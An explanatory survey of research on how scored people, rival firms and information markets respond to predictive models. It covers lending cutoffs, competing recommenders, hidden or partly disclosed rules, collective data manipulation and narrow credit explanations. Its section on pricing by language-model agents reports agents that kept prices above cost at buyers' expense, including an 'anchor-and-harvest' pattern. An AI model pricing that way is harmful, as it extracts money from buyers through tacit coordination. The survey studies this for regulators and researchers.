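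As with a single model, owners can make retraining settle by adding a penalty that increases the curvature of the loss, but the penalty introduces a permanent error. If the two sites with a cross effect of 0.8 each increase the curvature by 20 percent, ρ(Γ) falls from 1.1 to 0.92. If only one site adds the penalty, 20 percent is not quite enough to make retraining settle, so that site has to accept a larger error, even though both sites benefit.

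Nobody has yet shown that measured values of ρ(Γ) predict instability in a real market. Each entry of Γ describes how one owner's best model would have changed if another owner had deployed a different one. A recession can change two banks' models at once and look like one bank's effect on the other. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need something close to an experiment, such as a bank changing its cutoff in some towns but not others.

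Earlier research by Piliouras and Yu found that many owners together can produce chaos. In their model, each fund divides a total weight of 1 among several facts about the economy, and the funds' combined forecasts push the outcome away from what they predict. Each fund adjusts its weights by a step whose size depends on a learning rate, rather than refitting fully each time. If the steps are small enough, the weights settle at values that are both stable and optimal. But Piliouras and Yu proved that, for any fixed learning rate, the system can become chaotic once the funds' total influence passes a certain level. In this kind of chaos, paths from two slightly different starting points can keep coming together and separating forever.

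In one of the paper's simulations, the funds weigh two facts, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a total influence of 14. The stable weight on one fact is 0.7. If the funds start at 0.20, the paper's formula gives weights of 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47 over the next five rounds. By the same formula, the weight could settle near 0.7 if the funds' total influence were below about 8.5. Even if each fund stays as cautious as before, their combined reaction becomes too strong for the weight to settle as more funds enter the market.

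The chaos here arises from a particular way of updating, even though a stable and optimal set of weights exists, and smaller steps would prevent it. The losses that Mahrous and Di Pietro proved occur under every way of updating, but only in specially constructed cases and for a limited time.

### Better models and the users they miss

Owners also compete for users, and then how accurate a model is matters less to its owner than which users it is accurate about. Suppose three music apps must each choose whether to play rock or jazz to a new listener. Of 100 listeners, 60 want rock and 40 want jazz. Listeners choose an app that plays what they want, and split evenly if several do. The numbers come from *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023).

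Suppose three music apps have no data on individual listeners. Two play rock and get 30 listeners each, while the third plays jazz and gets 40. No app gains by switching, and every listener can hear the genre they want. Now suppose the apps have data on each listener's age group. Of the 50 younger listeners, 30 want jazz and 20 want rock. Of the 50 older ones, 40 want rock and 10 want jazz. The younger listeners can still hear either genre, because an app that plays them rock gets all 20 rock fans. But all three apps play rock to the older listeners, because each gets about 13 of them that way and would get only 10 by switching to jazz. As a result, no app plays jazz to the ten older listeners who want it.

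| Listeners who get what they want | All apps use the most accurate model | Apps compete for listeners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age unknown | 60 | 100 |
| Age known | 70 | 90 |

Better data makes the best single model more accurate but can leave users worse off when firms compete. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that with two options and m equally well-known firms, a minority among people who look alike in the data gets served only if its share is above 1/m. For example, if older listeners look alike in the data and more than a sixth of them prefer jazz, one of six competing music apps would play it to them. If the data improves enough, the neglected minorities become very small, and users' error falls again.

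The researchers found the same pattern in simulations that used 50,000 photographs to represent users. Between three and eight firms competed to label the photographs, using features from image-recognition networks of different quality. With ten possible labels, features from a network called ResNet18 led to fewer errors for users than features from VGG16, although a single firm would have been more accurate with VGG16. But the effect depends on the market. With two firms of unequal reputation, better data hurt users in only one of three theoretical settings.

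Einav and Rosenfeld (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *A Market for Accuracy*. They found that competition helps users, under almost the same assumptions about how users choose. In their experiments, two to six firms started with the same highly accurate model and took turns revising their own copies. The share of users for whom at least one firm was right rose by 17 to 64 percent, depending on the data and the number of firms, and the market settled within two rounds.

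Users gained because firms had a reason to serve people whom their rivals got wrong. A firm maximising its market share should give each user a weight of 1/(1 + r), where r is the number of rivals that are right about that user. In one market with three firms, the leading firm had a 36 percent share even though it was right about fewer than half of all users. For 28.5 percent of users, it was the only firm that was right.

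The two papers mostly differ in what they compare. Einav and Rosenfeld compare firms that compete with firms that all use the same accurate model (across a row of the table). Jagadeesan and colleagues hold competition fixed and improve the data (down the right-hand column). Einav and Rosenfeld also found the effect of improving the data. With two firms, everyone had an accurate option when the models used only two features, but only 84 percent did when the models used all the available features.

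Both papers assume that users can tell which firm is right about them. This is reasonable for music, where a listener can try all three apps, but not for a medical diagnosis. If the 100 listeners chose at random among two rock apps and one jazz app, only about 53 would get what they wanted, fewer than if all three played rock. The papers are also of little use for understanding lending, because a risky borrower wants a bank that approves her rather than one that judges her accurately. Einav and Rosenfeld add that real firms may keep their models private or make it hard for customers to leave.

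### Selling predictions and keeping rivals out

Prices and entry costs can turn competition against users. In *Markets for Models*, Dasaratha, Ortner and Zhu (2025) study firms that sell predictions to a buyer, such as a bank that pays for estimates of credit risk. The buyer can purchase several predictions and average them. A model's expected squared error has three parts:

error = squared bias + variance + noise

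Bias is the error that would remain if a firm averaged its predictions over many new datasets. Variance is the error that comes from the particular dataset the firm happened to collect, and noise is the part of the outcome that nobody can predict. If firms have separate data, averaging their predictions reduces the variance but does not remove a bias they share.

A second firm is therefore worth most to the buyer when models have high variance, so improving the models can leave the market with one seller. In one of the paper's examples, entering the market costs 0.25, the noise is 1, the models have no bias, and a buyer without any model has an error of 5. If each model has a variance of 0.5, averaging two of them lowers the error by 0.25, just enough to cover the second firm's entry cost. After paying both firms, the buyer is 3.25 better off than without a model. If the variance falls to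 0.4, a second model is worth only 0.2, so only one firm enters, and it charges everything its prediction is worth, leaving the buyer no better off than without a model.

An incumbent can also choose a less accurate model to keep a rival out. Dasaratha and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, an incumbent will do this by accepting more bias than is best for accuracy when the firms' models err in the same direction. Suppose a possible entrant's model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, and entry costs 0.8. The incumbent can choose an unbiased model with a variance of 2, or one with the entrant's bias and a variance of 1.1. The table leaves out noise, which is the same in every case.

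| Incumbent's model | Error alone | Error averaged with entrant's | Most the entrant can charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Biased | 2.1 | 1.52 | 0.58 |

The entrant comes in only if the incumbent's model is unbiased, because averaging two models with the same bias reduces the buyer's error less. If the buyer's error without any model is 5, the incumbent earns 2.9 with a biased model and no competitor, but only 1 with an unbiased model and a shared market. The bias reduces the buyer's gain from 2 to zero.

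This works only if the incumbent can't easily change its model after the rival arrives. Once the rival had paid to enter, the incumbent would earn more by switching to the unbiased model (1 instead of 0.48), so a rival that foresaw the switch would still enter. In Einav and Rosenfeld's market, firms revise their models repeatedly, so the threat would do little to deter rivals. It is more plausible where changing a model takes years, for instance because a regulator has to approve it. All three papers are theoretical or use simulated competition, so they show what could happen, but not how often it does.

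### Performative power

A firm may also gain by changing how people behave. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by changing its model. For example, if video makers adapt the length of their clips to a platform's ranking, the platform's performative power is the largest average change in clip length that any model it could deploy would cause.

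A firm with little power over people's behaviour can do little better than fit its model to existing data. Only a powerful firm gains much from steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. A firm has the most power when it can set a separate rule for each person, because a single cutoff affects only the people close enough to reach it.

Outside options limit this power because they reduce what people will spend to satisfy the firm. If a loan is worth 10 to applicants and changing their score costs 1 per point, nobody will move more than 10 points from their natural score. If another lender offers everyone a loan worth 7, nobody will move more than 3. Hardt and colleagues proved that the firm's power, measured in the cost of moving, is at most twice the surplus its offer gives people over their best alternative. The factor of two allows for people who have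 already moved one way and might now move the other. The other lender therefore lowers the upper limit on the firm's power from 20 to 6.

Direct competition can eliminate the power. Suppose two banks offer identical loans, applicants always go to the bank with the lower cutoff, and neither bank will use a cutoff that loses money. Each undercuts the other until lending breaks even. A bank that then raised its cutoff would lose its applicants to its rival and change nobody's behaviour, so its power is zero. This result depends on the loans being perfect substitutes. If borrowers found it hard to switch banks, the banks would regain some of the power.

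Even when neither bank has power on its own, the two together still influence applicants, who change their behaviour to reach the common cutoff. If the banks agreed to raise that cutoff, they would regain the power of a monopoly. Two video sites can likewise destabilise each other when neither would be unstable alone, because here too the combined effect differs from the separate ones.

Hardt and colleagues suggest measuring the power of search engines and recommenders by how much a result's position on the screen affects whether people choose it. If swapping the top two results changes the share of people who choose the one originally ranked first by 10 percentage points, the firm's power over what they choose is at least 0.1. A regulator could use existing experiments of this kind without first deciding which firms belong to the same market, which is often difficult in competition cases.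 The estimate assumes that what one person sees doesn't influence what another chooses.

### Pricing by language-model agents

When two shops sell the same product and buyers always choose the cheaper, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Whether pricing programs reach that outcome depends on how they learn. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two standards for a program that learns from experience. A program has no external regret if no fixed price would have earned it more. It has no swap regret if it also couldn't have earned more by following a rule such as "charge $9 whenever I charged $10".

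Suppose two sellers have no costs, can charge only whole-dollar prices and share ten buyers a week. Over 20 weeks, both charge $10 in seven weeks, $6 in six weeks and $4 in seven weeks. Each earns $670. If one seller had charged a single price throughout, it would have earned at most $660, by charging $4, so neither has any external regret. But if one seller had charged $9 in the weeks when both charged $10, it would have taken all ten buyers and earned $630 in those weeks instead of $350. A program that corrects this kind of mistake will not keep prices high for long.

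Maiti and colleagues proved that two pricing programs with no external regret can sustain high prices, whereas two with no swap regret drive prices down to within about one price step of cost. One program of each type can still keep prices high in some markets. With three or more sellers, two programs with no swap regret are enough to bring prices down. The profit that programs with no external regret can sustain shrinks exponentially as more sellers enter, and in the paper's examples it was negligible beyond five sellers. The proofs establish which prices are possible, but they don't predict which prices a particular program will reach.

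In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (October 2026) tested actual programs and then added language models. They first paired seven standard learning programs in every combination. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 markets had reached competitive prices. Markets in which both programs learned only from their own results needed a median of 600,000 rounds to reach them, which is more than a year if prices change every minute.

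Language-model agents adapted faster and earned more than these slow learners, partly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that used the rival's price to calculate what they would have earned at every other price.

When language-model agents competed with copies of themselves, prices depended on how the researchers set up the agents. Agents that chose a single price every round, after reading the full history of both sellers' prices, kept prices high. Other agents received a summary of past results every 25 rounds and replied with a set of probabilities, from which a program drew the prices for the next 25. Their prices moved towards the competitive level. The researchers could imitate the second type with a simple rule that keeps most of the previous probabilities, favours recently profitable prices and tries only a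 few higher ones. Failed attempts at a high price therefore push later prices down.

The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't establish which difference matters most. Bichler and colleagues argue that a full record of the rival's prices makes it easier for agents to recognise and keep to a high price.

Mixed markets produced a pattern that the researchers call "anchor-and-harvest". An agent that read the full history set a high price, and an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices learned to charge a little less. Sometimes the first agent briefly cut its price to win sales or returned to the highest price allowed. Prices never settled, but both sellers could keep them above cost, at the buyers' expense.

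To judge a pricing agent, competition authorities would therefore need to know what information it has access to and how often it sets a price, as well as its instructions and underlying model. Asking a language model for every price is expensive, so sellers of cheap goods have a reason to choose the design that consults it only every 25 rounds. That design led to lower prices when both sellers used it, so the cost of using the model may help buyers in some markets.

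## Who gains when the scored understand the model

An applicant who can't see a bank's scoring rule has to act on a guess about it, which she may base on what she hears from friends who applied or on advice online. A bank that hides its rule to prevent gaming must then predict how people will respond to their guesses.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as the extra error that a model makes because people have to guess how it works:

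price of opacity = error when applicants guess the rule − error when they know it

Ghalme and colleagues study an owner that adjusts its rule to allow for gaming by well-informed applicants, then keeps the rule secret. If the "price of opacity", the error that secrecy adds, is positive, the owner would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

In the earlier bank example, good risks start at 60 or above, approval is worth 10, and each extra point costs 1, so a published cutoff of 70 lets in exactly the good risks. Suppose the bank hides the cutoff and everybody believes it is 69. Good applicants who start between 60 and 68 raise their scores to 69, the applicant at 69 does nothing, and the bank refuses all ten. The guess is only one point too low, but it changes the outcome for ten people because applicants who respond to a cutoff gather right at it. Guessing too high does less harm. If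 everybody believes the cutoff is 72, applicants who start between 62 and 69 raise their scores two points more than they need to and get their loans, and only those at 60 and 61 give up.

In this set-up, secrecy can turn approvals into refusals but never the reverse. Ghalme and colleagues proved that secrecy raises a rule's error rate whenever it changes the outcome for a share of applicants more than twice the rule's error rate when public. Suppose a public rule makes the wrong decision for 5 percent of applicants. Secrecy can then correctly turn away at most 5 percent, so if it turns away more than 10 percent whom the public rule would have approved, most of those refusals are new mistakes.

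Hiding the cutoff can also reduce the bank's mistakes. If the bank had left its cutoff at 60, publishing it would let in the ten bad risks between 50 and 59. If the bank hides the cutoff and everybody guesses 59, all ten fall short and the bank makes no mistakes. Secrecy and a higher cutoff both correct for the same problem, so a bank that uses both may overcorrect.

Ghalme and colleagues tested how hiding a lender's scoring rule from applicants affects its accuracy, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. Simulated applicants could change six features, such as their available credit, and inferred the rule from a sample of other people's outcomes. With small samples, the error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than when applicants knew the rule. With 4,096 cases each, far more than any borrower could collect, it was still about 4 points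 higher. They measured error against Prosper's own risk ratings, so the test doesn't show how many more loans would have gone bad.

By contrast, the phone experiment in Kenya, which observed real people, found a negative price of opacity. The typical error of the manipulation-robust rules was 42 cents lower when participants couldn't see them. One likely reason is that payments rose steadily with each action, so a wrong guess could not leave anyone just short of a cutoff. The case against secrecy is therefore strongest where a small misjudgement can make an applicant miss a cutoff and get nothing.

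A bank that knew what applicants believed could avoid most of the damage. If they all believed the cutoff was 69 whatever the bank did, it could set the cutoff at 69 and misjudge only the applicant at 59. But by hiding the rule, the bank also loses its best way of predicting their behaviour. The same problem arises when an owner picks its rule at random for each applicant. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, found that the owner can do almost as well as the best single rule in the long run if applicants see which rule it drew, but has no such guarantee if they know only the odds of each rule being drawn.

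### A firm that gives away a useful secret

A firm can profit from publishing the rule it uses to score people, even when doing so makes one of its best predictors worthless. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that hires at a fixed wage and cannot see which applicants are talented. The firm can see their education, which makes them more productive, and a second feature that is correlated with talent but has no effect on the work. The second feature is very easy to fake, but applicants don't know what it is unless the firm tells them.

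Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants are talented and the job pays $10,000. A talented worker produces $16,000, and an untalented one produces nothing. Education adds $4,000 to either worker's output, and it costs a talented applicant $6,000 and an untalented one $12,000. The second feature is whether an applicant wears glasses, and 40 of the talented applicants and 10 of the untalented ones do.

If the firm keeps this secret, a talented applicant has an 80 percent chance of having the right feature, so she can expect $8,000 without studying. Education would guarantee her the job but leave her only $4,000 after its cost. Nobody studies, and the firm hires the 50 people with glasses. They produce $640,000 and the firm pays them $500,000 in wages, so it gains $140,000.

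If the firm reveals the algorithm, every applicant wears glasses. The talented now have to study to stand out, and the others don't copy them because studying would cost them $12,000, which is more than the job pays. The firm hires the 50 talented applicants, who now produce $20,000 each, and gains $500,000. Applicants as a group are worse off, since the talented have paid for an education they previously didn't need and the others no longer get hired by luck.

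The result reverses when education is cheap. If it costs the talented $1,000 and the others $1,500, everybody studies whether or not the algorithm is published. Publishing it then only makes the glasses useless as a clue, so the firm can't tell the applicants apart and hires all 100.

| Cost of education (talented, others) | Algorithm | People hired | Firm's gain | Applicants' gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
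| $6,000, $12,000 | Secret | 50 | $140,000 | $500,000 |
| $6,000, $12,000 | Public | 50 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| $1,000, $1,500 | Secret | 50 | $340,000 | $375,000 |
| $1,000, $1,500 | Public | 100 | $200,000 | $875,000 |

A firm can have more reason to publish its algorithm when the secret clue it relies on is more accurate. Suppose a job is worth $10,000, education costs talented people $2,500, and the firm treats glasses as a sign of talent. If 70 percent of talented people wear glasses, they study anyway, because studying guarantees the job and leaves them $7,500, while relying on the clue is worth only $7,000 on average. Publishing the algorithm changes nothing. If 80 percent wear glasses, relying on the clue is worth $8,000, so they study only if the firm publishes the algorithm and makes the clue useless.

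Wang and colleagues also conclude that both sides can gain from openness when education costs are moderate and education raises productivity enough. For instance, if education cost the talented $5,000 and the others $6,000, by their formula the firm would gain from openness only if education added more than about $5,300 to a worker's output, instead of $4,000. But this conclusion seems to rest on a mistake. It assumes that under secrecy only talented applicants study, and that the firm hires everyone who does. An untalented applicant could then gain $4,000 by spending $6,000 on education and collecting $10,000. Relying on the secret clue would bring her at most $2,000, so she would study too.

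The argument for a conflict of interest is sounder in the first example, but it depends on a fixed wage, which lets the firm keep everything that better workers add. Applicants get nothing for their education except the job. If employers had to bid for educated workers, part of the firm's $360,000 gain would go to those workers.

### Telling applicants part of the rule

A firm can also give true but incomplete information about its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) describe an employer that tells candidates which topics an interview will cover and a lender that says it ignores collateral. In their model, applicants start with beliefs about which rule the firm uses, and the firm may rule out some of the possibilities but never the true one.

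Suppose an employer uses a test scored out of 100, and applicants' true scores are spread evenly across the range. Only applicants with a true score of at least 95 are qualified. Passing is worth 50 to each applicant, and raising a score costs 1 per point. If the employer publishes its cutoff, the best cutoff it can set is 100. Everyone who starts at 50 or above then raises their score to 100, so the employer wrongly accepts the 45 percent of applicants who start between 50 and 95 and judges only 55 percent correctly.

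Now suppose the cutoff is 100 but applicants think there is a 90 percent chance that it is 90. An applicant at 70 will put in 20 units of effort to reach 90. Going on to 100 would take another 10 units and add only a 10 percent chance of passing, which is worth 5 units to her, so she stops at 90 and fails. Qualified applicants are already within five points of 100, so the extra effort is worthwhile for them, and they are the only ones who pass.

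In this example from Cohen and colleagues, the employer gets that result by saying nothing, because applicants' initial beliefs happen to produce it. Partial disclosure is useful when they don't. Suppose applicants initially think the cutoff is 80 with a probability of 50 percent, 90 with 45 percent and 100 with 5 percent. The last few points then seem worth only 2.5, so qualified applicants below 97.5 don't try to gain them, and the employer wrongly rejects them. If the employer truthfully announces that the cutoff is not 80, the probability of a cutoff of 90 rises to 90 percent and that of 100 to 10 percent, and the employer's decisions are perfect again.

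This accuracy harms many applicants. Everyone who starts between 45 and 90 spends money or effort to reach 90, and all of them fail. The announcement is true, but it works only because they keep believing something false. The model covers only one round, and that belief is unlikely to last once people compare results. The employer also has to know what applicants believe. Even then, choosing the best announcement is computationally hard for arbitrary beliefs, though Cohen and colleagues found efficient methods when applicants consider all the possible cutoffs equally likely.

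### Who learns the rule first

Some applicants guess the rule better than others. In a further simulation, Ghalme and colleagues used the social network among Prosper's users and assumed that each person learned the rule from the features and outcomes of friends and friends of friends. One well-connected borrower had seen both approvals and refusals, correctly judged that she would pass, and changed nothing. Another would have passed without changing anything, but all except one of her contacts had been refused. She misjudged the rule and made changes that caused her to be refused too. A third had few contacts and didn't try to qualify, because she wrongly thought it wasn't worth the changes it would require.

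These are single cases, but the wider pattern was similar. Among good applicants who would have got a loan if they had known the rule, about half did not get one when they had seen only a few other cases. That share fell as they saw more cases.

People without informed friends can pay for advice, but the advice is worth most to those who can afford to act on it. Suppose again that the bank's cutoff is 70 and everybody believes it is 69. An applicant who scores 62 and pays 1 for each extra point would spend 7 to reach 69 and get nothing. If she learns the true cutoff, she spends 8 on an approval worth 10, so the information improves her result by 9, from a loss of 7 to a gain of 2. An applicant with the same score who pays 2 a point gains nothing from the information, because reaching either 69 or 70 would cost her more than the loan is worth.

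The gains also change as more people learn the cutoff. Suppose the bank has 100 applicants at every score, and only those who know the cutoff ever raise their scores. If 40 in every 100 know it, a cutoff of 60 lets in 400 bad risks, while a cutoff of 70 would turn away 600 good ones, so the bank does best to stay at 60. The informed bad risks gain at the bank's expense. If 60 in every 100 know it, a cutoff of 60 lets in 600 bad risks, while a cutoff of 70 would turn away only 400 good ones, so the bank does best to move to 70. The informed bad risks then lose their loans. Informed good risks between 60 and 69 have to pay to raise their scores for approvals they used to get for free, and uninformed ones get no loan. The first people to learn a rule can therefore benefit from it, but once enough others learn it, even the informed may be worse off than when nobody knew.

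### Thinking one step ahead

An applicant who knows the current rule might try to do better by predicting the next one. A job seeker may drop a popular keyword from her résumé because she expects it to lose its value once everybody uses it. *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) studies whether this reasoning helps applicants, using the concept of level-k thinking from behavioural economics. A level-1 thinker responds to the current model. A level-2 thinker assumes that everybody else is at level 1, works out which model would result, and responds to that one. A thinker at any higher level likewise assumes that everybody else is one level below.

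Suppose a bank would give a feature a weight of 9 if no applicants adjusted that feature. The bank lowers the weight from 9 by half a point for each point of weight that applicants respond to. The table shows the weight after each retraining.

| Version | All applicants at level 1 | All applicants at level 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 6.19 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 6.05 |
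| 5 | 6.19 | 6.01 |

Level-1 applicants overreact to the weight of 9, so the bank cuts it too far, and then they underreact. Level-2 applicants expect the cut and adjust their features less, which makes the swings smaller. Both columns approach 6. At 6, the weight stops changing, so applicants who look ahead make the same choice and get the same payoff as those who don't.

Zhu and colleagues proved this for any mixture of levels, provided that the population's response is weak enough for ordinary retraining to settle. When everybody is at level 1, each retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most some fraction ρ; when everybody is at level k, that fraction is ρᵏ. In a simulation with credit records, the model also approached the same stable point faster when people were at higher levels. A person who reasons at a higher level than the others may still gain,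 but only until the model settles, because she can predict its path but not change it.

### When a group can steer the model

A group acting together can change what a model predicts after retraining. Suppose a delivery company pays couriers according to a model's forecast of how long each delivery takes, and trains the model on times that its 1,000 couriers report. Deliveries actually take 20 minutes. A courier who reports 25 raises the average by 0.005 minutes, which barely affects her pay. If all 1,000 report 25, the retrained model forecasts 25 and everyone's pay goes up. Coordinating changes to data to influence a model in this way is called algorithmic collective action.

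Zhu and colleagues define the benefit of coordination as how much more people get by choosing the best joint plan than by each responding alone. It is zero if the group and the model's owner want exactly the same thing, because each person's selfish choice already serves the group. It is also zero if their interests are exactly opposed, as when the group wants the model's error to be as large as possible. The group then loses as much as it gains from any pattern it puts into its data, because the owner retrains to reduce the error.

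Coordination pays when interests partly overlap. The delivery company wants forecasts that match the reported times, and the couriers want the forecasts to be high, so the company's own effort to be accurate gives the couriers what they want. Under some regularity conditions, Zhu and colleagues proved that

benefit of coordination ≤ Φ² / 2γ

Here γ measures how sharply the group's payoff curves as its plan changes. Φ is large when the group would gain if the model moved in some direction and the group's data would push it that way. A model is easiest to push in directions that hardly affect the owner's loss.

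A larger group can do worse than a smaller one. In a simulation with credit records, members misreported their age or number of dependents to increase the lender's error. Each member gained most when the group was tiny, because its data hardly affected retraining, and gained less as the group grew. A group that wants a particular result can also overshoot. If half the couriers report 30 minutes to get a forecast of 25, and the other half then joins them, the forecast will be 30 and customers may start to cancel orders. Zhu and colleagues found that three plans, designed for groups of 30, 50 and 80 percent of the population, each worked best at about the intended size.

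Each courier also has a reason to free ride on the campaign, because couriers who report honest times get the higher pay too, without risking a penalty for misreporting. Zhu and colleagues compare groups of given sizes and don't explain how a group would recruit or keep its members.

People can also act collectively through ordinary behaviour instead of false reports. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how music fans could coordinate their playlists to get a streaming service to recommend lesser-known artists. Changing one playlist had little effect, and the method needed many participants. Recommendations for other users stayed largely the same, which may give the service less reason to resist. The work did not include building an app to organise the fans.

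Campaigns are often split into several groups. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) gives guarantees of success that depend on how large the groups are and how well their goals agree. Each group can calculate its own guarantee from partial knowledge of the others. If half the couriers report 25 minutes to raise their pay while the rest report 15 to attract customers, the forecast stays at 20 and neither group gets the change it wanted.

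### Sellers who profit from the rule

When people learn which features a model rewards, others can sell them those features. For example, university admissions that depend on test scores have created a large market for preparation courses. Most research on strategic classification treats the cost of changing a feature as fixed, but *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (Sommer, Hikri and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model helps set the price.

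In this market, each feature has one seller, who can supply any amount at no cost. Applicants buy whichever feature adds most to their score per dollar, so a seller who charges more per point of score than the others sells nothing. Prices are therefore proportional to the weights in the scoring formula. If a maths mark counts twice as much as an essay mark, tutoring that adds one maths mark costs twice as much as tutoring that adds one essay mark.

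Suppose a university admits everyone with at least 60 points, but only applicants who reach 60 without buying points are qualified. One applicant starts at each score from 40 to 69, and each would pay up to $1,000 to get in. If sellers charge $100 a point, only the ten unqualified applicants closest to the cutoff buy, and the sellers earn $5,500. If they charge $50 a point, all 20 unqualified applicants buy, and the sellers earn $10,500. The sellers therefore choose the lower price, everyone gets in, and the sellers collect more than half of the $20,000 that admission is worth to the buyers.

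When the university raises its cutoff to 70, as the bank did, the sellers cut their price from $100 a point to about $33. Even the applicant who starts at 40 can then afford the 30 points she needs, so the university still admits everybody. The higher cutoff would have restored accuracy if the price had stayed the same. The sellers' revenue rises to $15,500, partly because applicants who were qualified all along now have to pay too. Sommer and colleagues found similar behaviour for many other distributions of scores. In most cases, more than 95 percent of the people below the cutoff bought their way over it.

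A model's owner can sometimes regain accuracy by exploiting differences in wealth. In one simulation, qualified applicants had five times as much to spend as unqualified ones. After the market had formed, a model that used the informative feature was right only 29 percent of the time. A model that used an uninformative feature was right 96 percent of the time, because the price settled at a level where those who could pay were mostly the richer, qualified applicants. The second model was accurate because it selected for wealth, so it would reject a qualified applicant who was poor.

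The sellers' share of the gain depends on their market power. Sommer and colleagues assume that sellers don't undercut each other. If many tutors taught the same subject and competed on price, applicants would keep more of the gain. Getting past the cutoff would also become cheaper, which would leave the university no better off. The study used simulated markets, so it doesn't measure how much real test-preparation companies or credit-repair firms earn from changes in a model.

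### Explanations that protect the model

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants a right to the specific reasons a lender refused them, which can force the lender to reveal something about its model. Lenders worry that rivals could collect these explanations and use them to copy the model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes explanations that are true but narrow enough to reveal little about the model.

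The Faithful Defense method works for models made of simple rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. Suppose one rule is to refuse everybody with an income below $5,000. A 19-year-old applicant with a lower income might receive the explanation "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". The model does refuse everyone who fits this description, but the explanation doesn't reveal that it also refuses older people with the same income. The method adds a few conditions like the age limit, chosen so that the explanation covers as few people in the lender's records as possible. If an old explanation fits a new applicant, the lender reuses it and reveals nothing more about the model.

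Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three sets of credit data, with simulated attackers who could submit 2,000 applications to each model. The narrow explanations covered fewer refused applicants than the model's actual rules did. On the FICO and German credit data, attackers also usually needed more applications to build an accurate copy, and the explanations sometimes barely helped them. On the third dataset, the reported effect was smaller and the benefit less clear. All the method's explanations were true of the model, whereas those from LIME, a popular tool that approximates a model around a single case, wrongly implied a refusal for about 20 percent of the FICO applicants whom the model would have approved.

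Zhong and colleagues say that applicants could use such explanations to check their data, appeal or improve their situation. The added conditions make it harder for applicants to know what to improve. The 19-year-old might wait until she is 21 and apply again, and the lender might refuse her for the same low income. If an explanation contains one real condition and three added ones, and she picks one at random to change, she has a one in four chance of picking the real one. Even if she does, the lender may refuse her under another rule, because the explanation needs to give only one reason for the refusal. The tests measured how well the method protects lenders and did not include applicants trying to use the explanations.

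A model's owner can also limit disclosure by recommending an action to each person without publishing the rule, a 2022 proposal by Harris and colleagues that Cohen and colleagues mention. A lender could tell the 19-year-old that she would qualify with an income of $5,000 if she changed nothing else. That would save her from waiting two years for nothing, but it would also give a rival the exact cutoff that the narrower explanation was meant to obscure.

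## Who gains from research into what predicts and how models work

Lenders that keep their models secret are often hiding them from rivals as well as applicants. A rival that learns which facts predict default can use them without paying for the research. The people and firms being scored may also learn what the research found, as companies did when they began to avoid the words on the published finance list. In both cases, whoever paid for the research may earn less from it than others do.

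Suppose a lender spends $5 million to find a signal that brings in $10 million of extra profit. Four rivals notice which borrowers it now accepts and copy the signal for free. The five lenders split the profit equally, so each rival gains $2 million, while the finder loses $3 million after paying for the research. Together, the five still gain $5 million.

A lender that expects this will wait for somebody else to do the research, and if they all wait, nobody does it. The five lenders could agree to pay $1 million each, and each would still make a profit of $1 million. But a lender that thinks the other four will go ahead without it can refuse to pay, copy the result and keep $2 million.

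A head start can make the research worthwhile. If the signal earns money at a steady rate and the finder has it alone for a share s of its useful life, the finder earns, in millions,

10s + 2(1 − s)

This covers the cost of 5 when s is three eighths, so a signal that is useful for eight years has to stay secret for three of them.

### Why anybody pays for information

Financial markets have an extreme form of this problem, because trading on news changes the price, which everyone can see. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argued that prices therefore cannot reflect all costly information. If they did, the people who paid for it would earn nothing from it and stop paying.

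Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $110 or $90, with equal probability, and it costs $3 a share to find out which. If nobody finds out, the price is $100, and a trader who learned the truth could make $10 a share, so somebody has a reason to look. But if informed traders push the price to $110 as soon as they get good news, they make nothing on the trade and lose the $3. Neither situation can last, but a price that rises only to $107 on good news can, because it leaves just enough profit to pay for the research. Grossman and Stiglitz call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". This equilibrium also requires prices to move for unrelated reasons, such as a pension fund needing cash. Otherwise anyone who saw a price of $107 would know that the share was worth $110.

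Rivals can study a lender's approvals to infer what the lender knows, somewhat as traders infer information from a price. By this argument, lenders will keep paying for research only where rivals copy slowly or imperfectly.

### When a private gain is somebody else's loss

The example of the five lenders assumed that the $10 million was a real gain, but the money might instead have come from other people. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) concludes that, with perfect, costless markets, a whole community should pay nothing to learn in advance which of several possible futures will occur.

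A trader who learns early that the harvest will fail can buy grain at the old price and profit, but only at the expense of whoever sold it to her. If everyone hears the news at the same time, the price rises immediately, but the amount of grain stays the same. The blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009) quotes this argument and objects that its conclusion defies common sense and experience. The objection is fair for most real knowledge, but the conclusion is about people who can only trade on the news. If farmers heard before planting, they could sow a hardier crop, which would make the news very valuable to everybody.

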